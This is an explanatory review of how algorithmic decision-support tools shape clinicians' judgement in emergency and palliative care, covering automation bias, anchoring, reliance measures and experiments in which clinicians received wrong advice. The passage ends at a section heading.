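# How algorithmic decision support affects clinicians' judgement: automation bias, opacity, and emergency and palliative care

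## What decision-support tools do, and how reliance on them is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice about a particular patient and leaves the decision to them. The advice may be an alert, a score, a mark on an image or a suggested diagnosis. Older tools apply rules that experts wrote. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which a computer extracts statistical patterns from past cases. These tools are often opaque, meaning that the user cannot see how the software reached its output.

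An accurate tool does not guarantee accurate decisions, because a clinician can ignore good advice and follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) argues that researchers should therefore evaluate the clinician and the software working together. An issue brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes how the clinician's job changes from making decisions to reviewing a machine's output, and warns that people do not always review well. Psychologists had already seen this problem in aviation and industrial process control, and much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from those fields.

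The main question is whether advice from these tools supports a clinician's judgement or replaces it. This is hard to answer in emergency medicine and palliative care (the care of people with serious illness), for different reasons. An emergency doctor may have only minutes to check the advice. A palliative care team usually has longer, but many of its decisions, such as when to start talking with a patient about dying, have no single correct answer to check the advice against.

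### Five kinds of tool

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses the term "clinical decision support" broadly. Its guidance for manufacturers, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), lists alerts, reminders, order sets for particular conditions, documentation templates and diagnostic support as examples. Five kinds of tool matter most for studying reliance.

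Rule-based alerts are probably the type of decision support clinicians meet most often. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, built a typical version for an experiment with 120 senior medical students. When the prescriber enters a drug, the software checks for problems, such as a dangerous interaction with another medicine, and displays a warning if it finds one. The prescriber then removes the drug, or overrides the warning and gives a reason. Overriding can become a habit. Clinicians dismiss some kinds of medication alert more than 90% of the time, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, and the habit leads them to miss the occasional important warning.

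A risk score condenses a patient's record into a number. Hospitals use such scores to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez cites one sepsis model, already in use, that had an "area under the curve" of 0.63 when researchers tested it independently. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, it would score the first higher about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

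Triage tools help emergency department nurses sort arriving patients by urgency. For example, a nurse enters a 58-year-old's age, chest pain, pulse and blood pressure. The software proposes level 2 on a five-level scale, where 1 is the most urgent, and the nurse accepts or changes it. The dangerous mistake is under-triage, which means rating a patient as less urgent than they are.

Image markers highlight parts of a medical image. During a colonoscopy, for example, the software draws a box on the live video around anything that resembles a polyp while the doctor steers the instrument.

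The newest kind of tool is the language-model adviser, an AI system trained on text that answers questions in prose. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) developed one for skin disease, described in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. It searches guidelines and textbooks, answers a clinical question and shows the passages it used.

Under American law, software that analyses a medical image, or a signal such as a heart tracing, remains a regulated device. Other software for clinicians is exempt from device regulation only if it meets four criteria. The last requires the maker to intend that clinicians can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Congress thus wrote into statute something close to the distinction between supporting judgement and displacing it. But the criterion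 concerns the maker's intention, so meeting it does not show how clinicians use the software.

### Where advice meets clinical reasoning

In the dominant account of diagnosis, which Sánchez summarises, doctors think in two ways. An experienced doctor recognises many conditions within moments by matching the patient to an illness script, a stored outline of who tends to get a disease, what goes wrong in the body and how it shows. In the slower, more deliberate mode, the doctor tests that match against other possible diagnoses. Experts switch between the two. Working memory holds only about four chunks of information, which limits how many diagnoses anyone can compare at once. Doctors also become less vigilant when they are tired, interrupted or have a heavy caseload.

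Gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and interventions aimed only at the biases have had inconsistent results. The evidence therefore doesn't support blaming errors on fast thinking and concluding that doctors need to slow down. A doctor who has never heard of a rare skin disease will not diagnose it by thinking for longer. On this view, advice should help most where it supplies missing knowledge or helps doctors tell two similar conditions apart, although Sánchez found no study that had tested the idea directly.

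Advice can enter this process before, during or after the clinician's own judgement. A triage recommendation appears before the doctor has met the patient, so it can influence which illness script comes to mind. An image marker appears while the doctor is searching the image. A prescribing alert appears after the doctor has chosen a drug, so it can only prompt them to reconsider. With a language model, the doctor chooses when to ask for advice.

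Sánchez distinguishes "calibrated" from "uncalibrated" reliance partly by this timing. In calibrated reliance, the clinician forms hypotheses first, treats the output as one more piece of evidence and investigates any disagreement. In uncalibrated reliance, the output comes to anchor the clinician's thinking, and the clinician defers to it when they disagree. Sánchez proposes these as two ends of a scale, but nobody has yet placed real clinicians on it or shown that their position affects patient outcomes.

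### Errors of reliance in one emergency case

A 72-year-old man with long-standing heart failure arrives at an emergency department short of breath. The cause is a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal clot lodged in an artery of the lung. A CT scan would reveal it, but worsening heart failure is the obvious explanation for his symptoms.

A clinician makes a commission error by acting on a decision-support tool's wrong advice. For example, a tool might list worsening heart failure as the diagnosis for a man with one swollen calf, a possible sign of a clot. The doctor has noticed the swelling but accepts the tool's diagnosis, prescribes a diuretic and orders no scan.

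Suppose software designed to warn of embolism gives no warning. A doctor who would have ordered the scan in a hospital without the software is reassured and doesn't order it. This is an omission error, in which the doctor is misled by a missing warning rather than by bad advice.

Under-reliance is the rejection of correct advice. It occurs if the warning does appear but the doctor closes it because the last twenty were false alarms, and the man is then no better off than in the other two versions.

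Automation bias is the tendency behind many commission and omission errors. Lyell and colleagues use the standard definition, under which a person treats automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", relying on the machine's output instead of checking. Not every error made with a tool is due to automation bias. In their experiment, each scenario contained one medicine that the patient should not have had. The students missed it in 77.8% of scenarios when the software failed to flag it, but also in 49.1% of scenarios when they had no alerts and knew it. Only the difference, about 29 percentage points, can count as the effect of the faulty tool, and an experiment without a no-tool comparison would have greatly overstated that effect.

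Anchoring, which means staying too close to the first answer or number one has seen or given, can happen without software. In the case above, the triage nurse might have typed "SOB/CHF", for shortness of breath and congestive heart failure, before the doctor came in. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 visits to US Veterans Affairs emergency departments by patients with heart failure who were short of breath, and compared those where the triage note mentioned heart failure with those where it did not. After adjustment for the patients' other characteristics, doctors tested for embolism in 8.8% of the first group and 13.4% of the second. When they did test, they tested 15.5 minutes later in the first group. They also diagnosed fewer embolisms in the emergency department in that group (0.08% against 0.23%). Yet within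 30 days the share of patients with a diagnosed embolism was about the same in both groups (1.2% and 1.1%), which suggests that the mention of heart failure did not reflect a real difference in risk and that some diagnoses came late.

The study is limited, as its authors acknowledge, because nurses do not write these notes at random. A patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" will probably tell the doctor the same. Still, it shows that a few words may be enough to steer a work-up, and a triage tool's output appears in the same place as the nurse's note.

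Automation bias and anchoring are explanations for commission errors, omission errors and under-reliance, and either may explain the same outcome. A doctor who accepts the software's wrong diagnosis of heart failure may be deferring to a machine or anchoring on the first diagnosis they saw. An experimenter could separate the two by attributing the same wrong diagnosis to a colleague or by showing it later. Anchoring can also cause under-reliance, as when a doctor who has already settled on heart failure dismisses a correct embolism alert. Confirmation bias is closely related to anchoring, but it affects how people search for and evaluate evidence. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* places anchoring earlier, in the weight a person gives to the initial information.

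### Two measures of reliance

The simplest measure of reliance, how often clinicians end up agreeing with the tool, is a poor one because much of that agreement would have occurred anyway and the measure doesn't account for whether the tool was right. The share of answers that clinicians change after seeing advice doesn't account for whether the advice was right either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on reliance, found that both measures were common and that 16 of the experiments reported plain accuracy.

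In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures that avoid these problems. The participant answers unaided, sees the tool's advice, and then answers again. The measures include only cases in which either the participant's first answer or the tool's advice was right, but not both.

- **Adoption of correct advice.** Of the cases where the clinician was first wrong and the tool right, this is the share in which the clinician switched to the tool's answer. Schemmer and colleagues call it relative AI reliance.
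- **Resistance to wrong advice.** Of the cases where the clinician was first right and the tool wrong, this is the share in which the clinician kept the right answer. Their term is relative self-reliance.

The measure of reliance excludes cases where the person and the tool agree from the start. If a doctor and a tool both diagnose heart failure and the doctor then confirms that diagnosis, nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the tool. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also excludes these cases.

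These measures can show whether a tool supports a clinician's judgement or displaces it. A clinician whose judgement the tool supports will switch often when the tool is right and seldom when it is wrong, so adoption and resistance will both be high. Complete displacement would put adoption at 100% and resistance at zero. Partial displacement is easier to miss. A clinician who sides with the tool in 80% of disagreements, but cannot tell when it is right, will have 80% adoption and 20% resistance. The two add up to 100% for any clinician who cannot tell good advice from bad, so a higher sum is evidence that the clinician is still using judgement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally draws a similar distinction between how often people follow advice and how well they recognise when they should.

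### From reliance to accuracy

Adoption and resistance determine how accurate the clinician will be with the tool, once one knows how often each of the two is right alone:

final accuracy = unaided accuracy + (adoption of correct advice × share of cases where only the tool is right) − ((1 − resistance to wrong advice) × share of cases where only the clinician is right)

The middle term represents the errors that the advice corrects, and the last term represents the right answers that clinicians abandon for wrong ones because of the advice. The formula assumes that when the clinician and the advice are both right or both wrong, the advice doesn't change whether the clinician's answer is right.

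In an invented set of 1,000 cases, the clinician is right in 700 without the tool, and the tool is right in 800. Both are right in 600 and both are wrong in 100, so only the tool is right in 200 and only the clinician is right in 100. If adoption and resistance are both 60%, the clinician corrects 120 of the 200 errors, gives up 40 of the 100 right answers, and finishes with 780 right answers.

| How the clinician handles disagreement | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | Correct out of 1,000 |
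|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the tool | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| Adoption 60%, resistance 60% | 120 | 40 | 780 |
| Sides with the tool in 80% of disagreements, indiscriminately | 160 | 80 | 780 |
| Always defers to the tool | 200 | 100 | 800 |
| Picks the right side every time | 200 | 0 | 900 |

The two clinicians whose rows end at 780 are equally accurate, but one exercises some judgement and the other none, and the one who exercises none loses twice as many right answers. Measuring reliance as well as accuracy reveals this difference. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a change to a tool can raise accuracy merely by getting people to follow it more often, so a rise in accuracy is weak evidence that they have become better at spotting its mistakes.

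In the table, the clinician with some judgement does better than before but still worse than someone who defers every time. To beat that score of 800 with adoption at 60%, resistance would have to exceed 80%. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if person and tool together outperform both the person alone and the tool alone. That seems a sensible definition of success for a partnership, but it is hard to meet when the tool performs better than the clinician, and a clinician can fall short of it while patients still benefit. A count of correct answers also does not distinguish a missed embolism from an unnecessary scan.

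Older definitions of over-reliance count every wrong final answer that follows wrong advice, including those where the clinician was wrong to begin with. In the invented example, the tool is wrong 200 times, and the clinician with 60% on both measures ends up wrong in 140 of those cases, an over-reliance rate of 70%. In only 40 of them did the clinician change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used the older approach, so readers cannot compare published rates of over-reliance without checking which definition each study used.

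The formula's assumption does not hold exactly in practice. Chanda and colleagues recorded 736 decisions by 46 physicians, who were right in 70.8% of them unaided and showed adoption and resistance of about 64% each. The formula predicts a final accuracy of 83.4%, but the actual figure was 82.6%. The difference comes from six decisions in which the physician started with the right answer, saw the tool agree, and still changed to a wrong one. An error of that size is tolerable for most purposes.

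### What the measures need

Resistance is harder to measure than adoption because good tools are seldom wrong. Of those 736 decisions, only 48 paired a physician who was right with a tool that was wrong, and the 95% confidence interval for resistance ran from 51% to 78%. Experimenters often plant errors or choose cases that the tool gets wrong. Schemmer and colleagues, who asked members of the public to spot fake hotel reviews, had a tool with 86% accuracy and selected cases so that half its advice was wrong. One can in principle put the resulting adoption and resistance into the formula with a tool's error rate in a real clinic. But people adjust to the quality of the advice they receive, so rates measured with deliberately poor advice may not apply there. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely on strong tools and under-rely on weak ones.

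Both measures also require a recorded first answer, which makes the clinician think before seeing the advice, as Sánchez's calibrated clinician already does. Giving that answer may also anchor the clinician to it. Everyone then gets a second look at the case, and some would have changed their minds without any advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used this answer-first design, but Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many working settings the advice is there from the start. Answer-first experiments may therefore overestimate how well clinicians resist wrong advice on an ordinary shift. The review also found that 20 of the 22 experiments recruited lay people or crowd workers, so the standard methods come largely from studies of people with no professional stake in the answer.

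The last requirement is a known right answer. A scan can show whether the man with heart failure had an embolism, but no test can establish that a conversation about dying should have taken place on a particular day. Adoption and resistance therefore have no clear meaning for decisions of that second kind.

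## Why clinicians follow or ignore advice: theories and their predictions

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed research on how people use automation and called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". Both occur in medicine. Pranav Rajpurkar, who runs a medical AI laboratory at Harvard, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI suggestions and sometimes discount valid findings. A good theory should predict when each will happen. There are five main theories, and more than one may be right.

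### Reduced attention

People may watch a machine less closely when it seldom fails. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) links such lapses to handling several tasks at once, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Emergency departments fit this description well. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, apply the theory to clinicians and describe complacency as partly "learned carelessness". They argue that experts are no better protected from it than beginners.

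If this account is right, omission errors should rise with the number of competing tasks and the time since the tool last failed. But Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite evidence of automation bias in people who have only one task, and suggest that the difficulty of checking the output may matter there. Divided attention is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

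### Saved effort and borrowed authority

Lyell and colleagues took their definition of automation bias from Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who in the 1990s had pilots fly simulated flights in airline-type cockpits with automated aids. Their idea that automated cues replace a vigilant search for information allows for two mechanisms. People may save effort by not looking at anything else, or they may see information that contradicts the computer but side with the computer because they credit it with more authority. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists both possibilities.

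In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tried to separate them. In one experiment, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a target aligned while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, against 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid could be wrong. Even so, they responded correctly to more events overall than students without it (88.67 against 83.68).

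Saved effort only partly explains this. Students with the aid reported working as hard as those without it, and they were no better with the joystick. Those who made more errors were more likely to say the aid let them off-load responsibility.

Skitka then gave seventy students the conflicting information directly, so they did not have to search for it. They read about a pilot whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They learned how often each source was right and chose which engine to shut down. On average they favoured neither source, and most chose whichever was more reliable. A similar scenario about a car gave the same result. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check the other information, not because they see it and discount it.

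That is evidence for the saved-effort explanation over the authority explanation, though the students were reading a short text, had nothing else to do, and were told each source's reliability in writing. In another of the experiments, training students about both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors. This complicates the conclusion, because the training should have reduced both errors if they came from the same failure to check.

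### Ordinary advice-taking

Perhaps the machine is beside the point, and wrong information misleads people whoever supplies it. Psychologists study advice with the answer-first design described earlier, using numerical estimates, and calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, then sees an advised figure of 60% and settles on 50%, they have moved halfway towards the advice and given it a weight of 0.5. According to Rosbach and colleagues, that is generally the rational weight for well-intentioned advice that is independent of one's own estimate. People typically move only about 30% of the way. In one study, general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI tool gave its advice an average weight of about 0.54.

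On this account, a colleague who is wrong as often as the tool should do as much harm. Researchers can test this by presenting the same wrong advice as coming from a human or from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice reduced accuracy under both labels. Omission errors are harder to explain this way because the clinician has received no advice, unless they treat the tool's silence as an all-clear. Researchers also disagree about whether errors that follow a language model's wrong answer show automation bias or the ordinary effect of misinformation.

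### Rational deference

Following a source that is more often right can be the best policy even though it sometimes fails. In the invented set of 1,000 cases used earlier, the tool alone was right in 200 and the clinician alone in 100. A clinician who cannot tell who is right in a given disagreement should therefore always side with the tool. So an experiment that shows only that clinicians followed wrong advice does not establish that they were unreasonable.

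When the clinician and the tool disagree, the tool is twice as likely to be right, so to overrule it the clinician needs evidence about the particular patient that outweighs those two-to-one odds. Suppose the clinician feels certain in 60% of the cases where only they are right, and in 20% of the cases where only the tool is right. Certainty is then three times as common when the clinician is right, which outweighs the odds. A clinician who kept their own answer when certain and otherwise switched to the tool's would get 820 answers right, compared with 800 if they always deferred.

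Ignoring advice can be just as rational. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, which often arise because nobody considered how rare the condition is when setting the alarm's threshold. If a condition affects 1% of patients, and a tool detects 90% of cases but also flags 10% of patients without it, then 1,000 patients will produce nine true alerts and 99 false ones. A doctor who assumes that an alert is false will be right about 11 times in 12. Whether the doctor should still act on the alert depends on how much worse a missed case is than a needless test.

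All of this requires clinicians to know how accurate the tool is, which is hard to learn from experience. The students in Skitka's study thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, even though they had just worked through 100 events with gauges that immediately showed the correct answer. Doctors often learn the outcome late or never. Even prompt feedback on 20 cases would reveal little about a tool's accuracy, because a tool with 85% accuracy has an 18% chance of making no more than one error, and a tool with 95% accuracy has a 26% chance of making two or more.

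Knowing a tool's average accuracy would not be enough either, because a tool can be accurate overall and poor for a particular kind of patient. Ly and colleagues studied breathless patients with heart failure, and embolism was so rare among them that a doctor would have to see more than 80, on average, to see one with an embolism that a tool could miss.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, argue that if people do not know how a recommendation relates to the truth, there is no single rational response to it without further assumptions about their beliefs. In their experiment, 377 Americans looked at photographs of people and estimated the probability that each was over 21, before and after seeing an AI recommendation. About half knew the AI's accuracy.

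Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, implies that people who are nearly certain should change their estimates little. Someone who is 98% sure that a person is under 21, and then hears the opposite from a tool with 80% accuracy, should still be about 92% sure. Someone with no opinion should move from 50% to 80%. The participants moved furthest when the recommendation contradicted a strong belief, which is roughly the reverse of what the rule implies. Those who knew the AI's accuracy showed the same pattern. This resembles ordinary advice-taking, where people close part of the gap between their own view and the advice, so a wider gap produces a larger move.

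Radiologists depart from the rational standard too. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Ignorance of the tool's quality does not seem to explain this, because the experimenters had told the radiologists that the AI's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning they matched how often the disease was present (*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, 2026). Many still overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own.

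Treating the tool's advice as independent evidence causes errors because the doctor and the tool often use the same information. For example, a doctor might put the odds of a clot at one to four. A blood test multiplies the odds by four, which makes the probability 50%. The software then flags the patient solely because of that test. If the doctor counts the flag as new evidence and multiplies by four again, they will get 80%, although the probability is still 50%.

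*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences mathematically. In its model, advice helps when the value of its new information exceeds the loss from combining it badly. When the doctor and the tool share little evidence, advice helps even a doctor who counts the shared evidence twice. When they share a moderate amount, a weak tool makes decisions worse and only a stronger one improves them. When they share a great deal, it is better for either the doctor or the tool to decide alone. A partly informative tool can therefore worsen the decisions of someone who tries to combine its advice with their own judgement, though the result does not refute the case for deferring completely to a better tool.

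The rational account is more convincing as a standard for judging reliance than as a description of how people behave. But it is still a good reason not to treat every commission error as a sign of bias.

### Anchoring on one's own first answer

Anchoring on a conclusion already reached predicts under-reliance, and the typical 30% weight of advice is consistent with it.

Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes software in Copenhagen that analysed emergency calls as they happened and alerted the dispatcher to a suspected cardiac arrest. It detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster. Yet in a randomised trial the alerts did not significantly increase the number of arrests that dispatchers recognised. The dispatchers may have already made up their minds. But many of the alerts were also false, and the software gave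 no reasons for any of them. Hildt points out that no study has investigated why the dispatchers disregarded the alerts.

The timing of an alert could help separate these explanations. If dispatchers act on an alert that arrives before they form a view but dismiss the same alert when it arrives later, anchoring is the likely cause. If they dismiss it at both times, distrust or false alarms are more plausible explanations.

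### What each account predicts

The predictions below follow from the logic of each account and assume that everything else stays the same.

| Account | More experience | Time pressure | Harder cases | Clinician answers before seeing advice | Tool errs less often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced attention | Little protection | More missed errors if tasks compete | More missed errors if the case draws attention away from monitoring | Fewer missed errors | Each error is more likely to go unnoticed |
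| Saved effort | Less following if checking becomes quicker | More following | More following if checking is laborious | Less following, because the work is already done | More following |
| Ordinary advice-taking | Less weight on advice | No clear prediction | More weight on advice | Partial movement towards the advice | More weight, as with a reliable colleague |
| Rational deference | Less following as the clinician's accuracy rises | More following, because haste harms only the clinician | More following if the case is harder for the clinician than for the tool | No effect | More following |
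| Anchoring on first answer | More resistance if first answers are firmer | Less adjustment | Less resistance if first answers are tentative | Less following of good and bad advice | Little effect |

Rosbach and colleagues tested two of these factors with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Each time, they had a time limit for half the images. The experts abandoned a correct assessment for an inaccurate AI estimate at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger and led the experts to give the AI's estimate more weight. This pattern fits explanations based on saving effort or rational deference better than one based on anchoring on a first answer, although an answer given two weeks earlier may be a weak anchor.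 Earlier studies disagree on whether time pressure increases or reduces dependence on automation.

Pathologists who were more experienced, or more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. This is only partial evidence against the view that expertise offers no protection, because someone who gives all advice less weight will also reject more of the good advice.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. Pure rational deference cannot easily explain this, since people have the same information in either order. Saved effort can explain it, because deferring no longer saves work once people have made their own decision. Anchoring can too, because people may stick to their first answer. Measuring how often clinicians adopt correct advice would help to distinguish the two, since clinicians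 who have already done the work can still recognise good advice, whereas anchored clinicians will reject some of it. The same paper cites evidence that explanations of the AI's output reduce over-reliance when checking that output is easy compared with solving the problem alone, which favours the saved-effort theory.

Hospital records rarely settle why clinicians follow or ignore advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism. They agreed with the AI in 97% of the cases where it found no embolism and 84% of those where it found one. In the first year they rejected 30% of the embolisms it reported. That rate later fell, which according to the paper "could reflect learning or automation bias". An independent verdict on the disputed scans would help distinguish these explanations. Radiologists who had learned when to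 trust the AI would accept more of its correct findings and still reject the false ones, whereas those who had stopped checking would accept more of both.

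## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

Hospital records leave the causes open, so researchers also run experiments in which they know the tool is wrong. This work began well before modern machine learning. A 2012 systematic review of automation bias by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt included a study of misdiagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that shows on an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity). According to Rosbach and colleagues' summary of the review, clinicians gave up a correct answer for the computer's wrong one at rates of 6% to 11%. A 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, which also covered electrocardiogram reading, found that wrong advice made a wrong judgement 26% more likely. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports that in breast screening, incorrect prompts from older detection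 software made readers miss cancers that they had found unaided.

### How much of the damage comes from the wrong advice

In a planted-error experiment, researchers choose cases whose correct answers are known, for example from a biopsy or a panel of specialists. They attach wrong advice to some cases and correct advice to the rest, and usually let the clinicians believe that a working product generated all of it. They then count the clinicians' wrong answers and compare that number with how many the same clinicians get wrong either without advice or with correct advice.

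The best-known example is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

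The 60-percentage-point gap in the inexperienced group's accuracy combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, because the 79.7% is their accuracy with correct advice. The researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with unaided reading, Diagnostic Imaging reported. The gap may also reflect a difference in difficulty between the two groups of mammograms.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) reports a Swedish experiment in which 259 primary care physicians and medical students looked at 21 photographs of eardrums. They had 30 seconds to decide whether each eardrum was normal, had fluid behind it or was acutely infected. They then saw the same photographs again, with probabilities that one of the researchers had made up and presented as AI output. For three of the 21 photographs,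 the highest probability was on the wrong diagnosis.

With this advice, participants were right 83% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 25% of the time when it was wrong. That 58-point gap is almost the same as the one for inexperienced radiologists reading mammograms. But unaided accuracy on the two groups of images had been 67% and 41%, so 26 of the 58 points were there before any advice, because the three images with wrong suggestions were harder. Correct advice then raised accuracy by 16 points on the first group, and wrong advice lowered it by 16 points on the second. The mammography gap may divide differently, but its full size is not a reliable measure of the harm from wrong advice.

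In the Swedish data, participants were initially right on 322 of the occasions when the suggestion was wrong. They gave up the right answer on 174 of these, so their resistance to wrong advice was 46%. Their adoption of correct advice was 51% (784 of 1,530). These two measures of reliance sum to 97%, close to the 100% expected from people who cannot tell good advice from bad.

That conclusion needs some caution because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its counts of individual decisions imply a final accuracy of 70%, but its headline figure is 75%, and the whole difference comes from cases where the advice was right. True adoption could be as high as 67%, but even then the participants would have shown only modest discernment. They did seem to sense which images were difficult. Before they saw any advice, their average confidence was 3.2 out of 6 on the three images with wrong suggestions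 and 4.0 on the others. People can be expected to rely more on advice when they are unsure, and here that left the participants exposed on the images where the advice was wrong.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

Both of those experiments concern commission errors. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) also examined omission errors, and it used a commercial product. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read them again with Lunit, which outlines any region it scores at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The software's errors were real, but the researchers had overrepresented them in the test set, which contained 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy cases in which it marked something.

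On the 14 missed cancers, median sensitivity (the share of cancers that a reader detects) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. The typical reader found ten alone and only five or six with help. Because the comparison is with unaided reading, this is better evidence of harm than the mammography figures from Dratsch's group.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib, who attributed the missed lesions to reduced search effort. The eye-tracking data point that way, because readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47 when reading these cases. But that drop of about 6% seems too small to explain why they found barely half as many cancers. Perhaps they looked at the lesions as before and took the absence of a mark to mean there was no cancer. A small change in the average could also conceal a failure to look at the lesion itself.

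The false marks, by contrast, improved readers' judgement of healthy cases. Median specificity, the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly clears, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers called the woman back when reading unaided, but only two did with the software. The low scores may have reassured them.

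These contrasting results may reflect differences in the effort needed for checking. A reader can check a mark by looking at it, but checking that nothing is missing means searching the whole image again. This fits the saved-effort account. However, every reader did the unaided round first, so the results could also be explained by readers simply becoming less willing to recall women by the second round. They would then have found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy cases.

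The results also depend on the cases. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) announced another eye-tracking study in which radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support and focused more on suspicious areas.

### Labels that outlast the evidence

In most planted-error experiments, the participants never learn the true answer. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, showed it to them after every case. They asked 105 physicians to imagine treating 60 patients who had an invented disease with a drug still under development. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since patients in both groups had a 70% chance of recovery with the drug and a 20% chance without it.

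The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients the AI had labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. At those rates, the second group would have about five fewer recoveries per 30 patients. The physicians later rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer was 50 for both, so they overestimated the drug's effectiveness for the first group and were about right for the second.

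In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. The physicians gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other. Although the correct effectiveness rating was zero, they rated it at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively.

Part of the problem is that physicians who follow a label see less of the evidence that could count against it. The average physician in the first experiment treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only three untreated patients for comparison. The physician could better test the labels by comparing those 27 with the roughly 17 treated patients in the other group, who recovered at the same underlying rate. But with groups this small, chance alone produces a difference in recovery rates of 14 percentage points or more about a third of the time, so an individual physician could reasonably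 have remained unsure. Such differences would favour each group equally often, so they cannot explain why physicians on average rated the drug higher for the "highly sensitive" group.

Vinas and colleagues concede that their participants may have been deferring sensibly. Doctors learn to treat established classifications as authoritative, and these doctors knew nothing else about the disease and had not been told whether the AI had been validated. This justifies their treatment decisions better than their ratings of the drug, because they had just watched its results when they rated it. It is also unclear whether the effect depends on AI. Every patient had an AI label, so the experiment could not compare AI labels with labels from another source, and the same team had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public using a classification that it did not describe as AI. Physicians'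 attitudes to AI, and how reliable they thought this system was, made no measurable difference to how often they gave the drug.

### Clinicians who hold back

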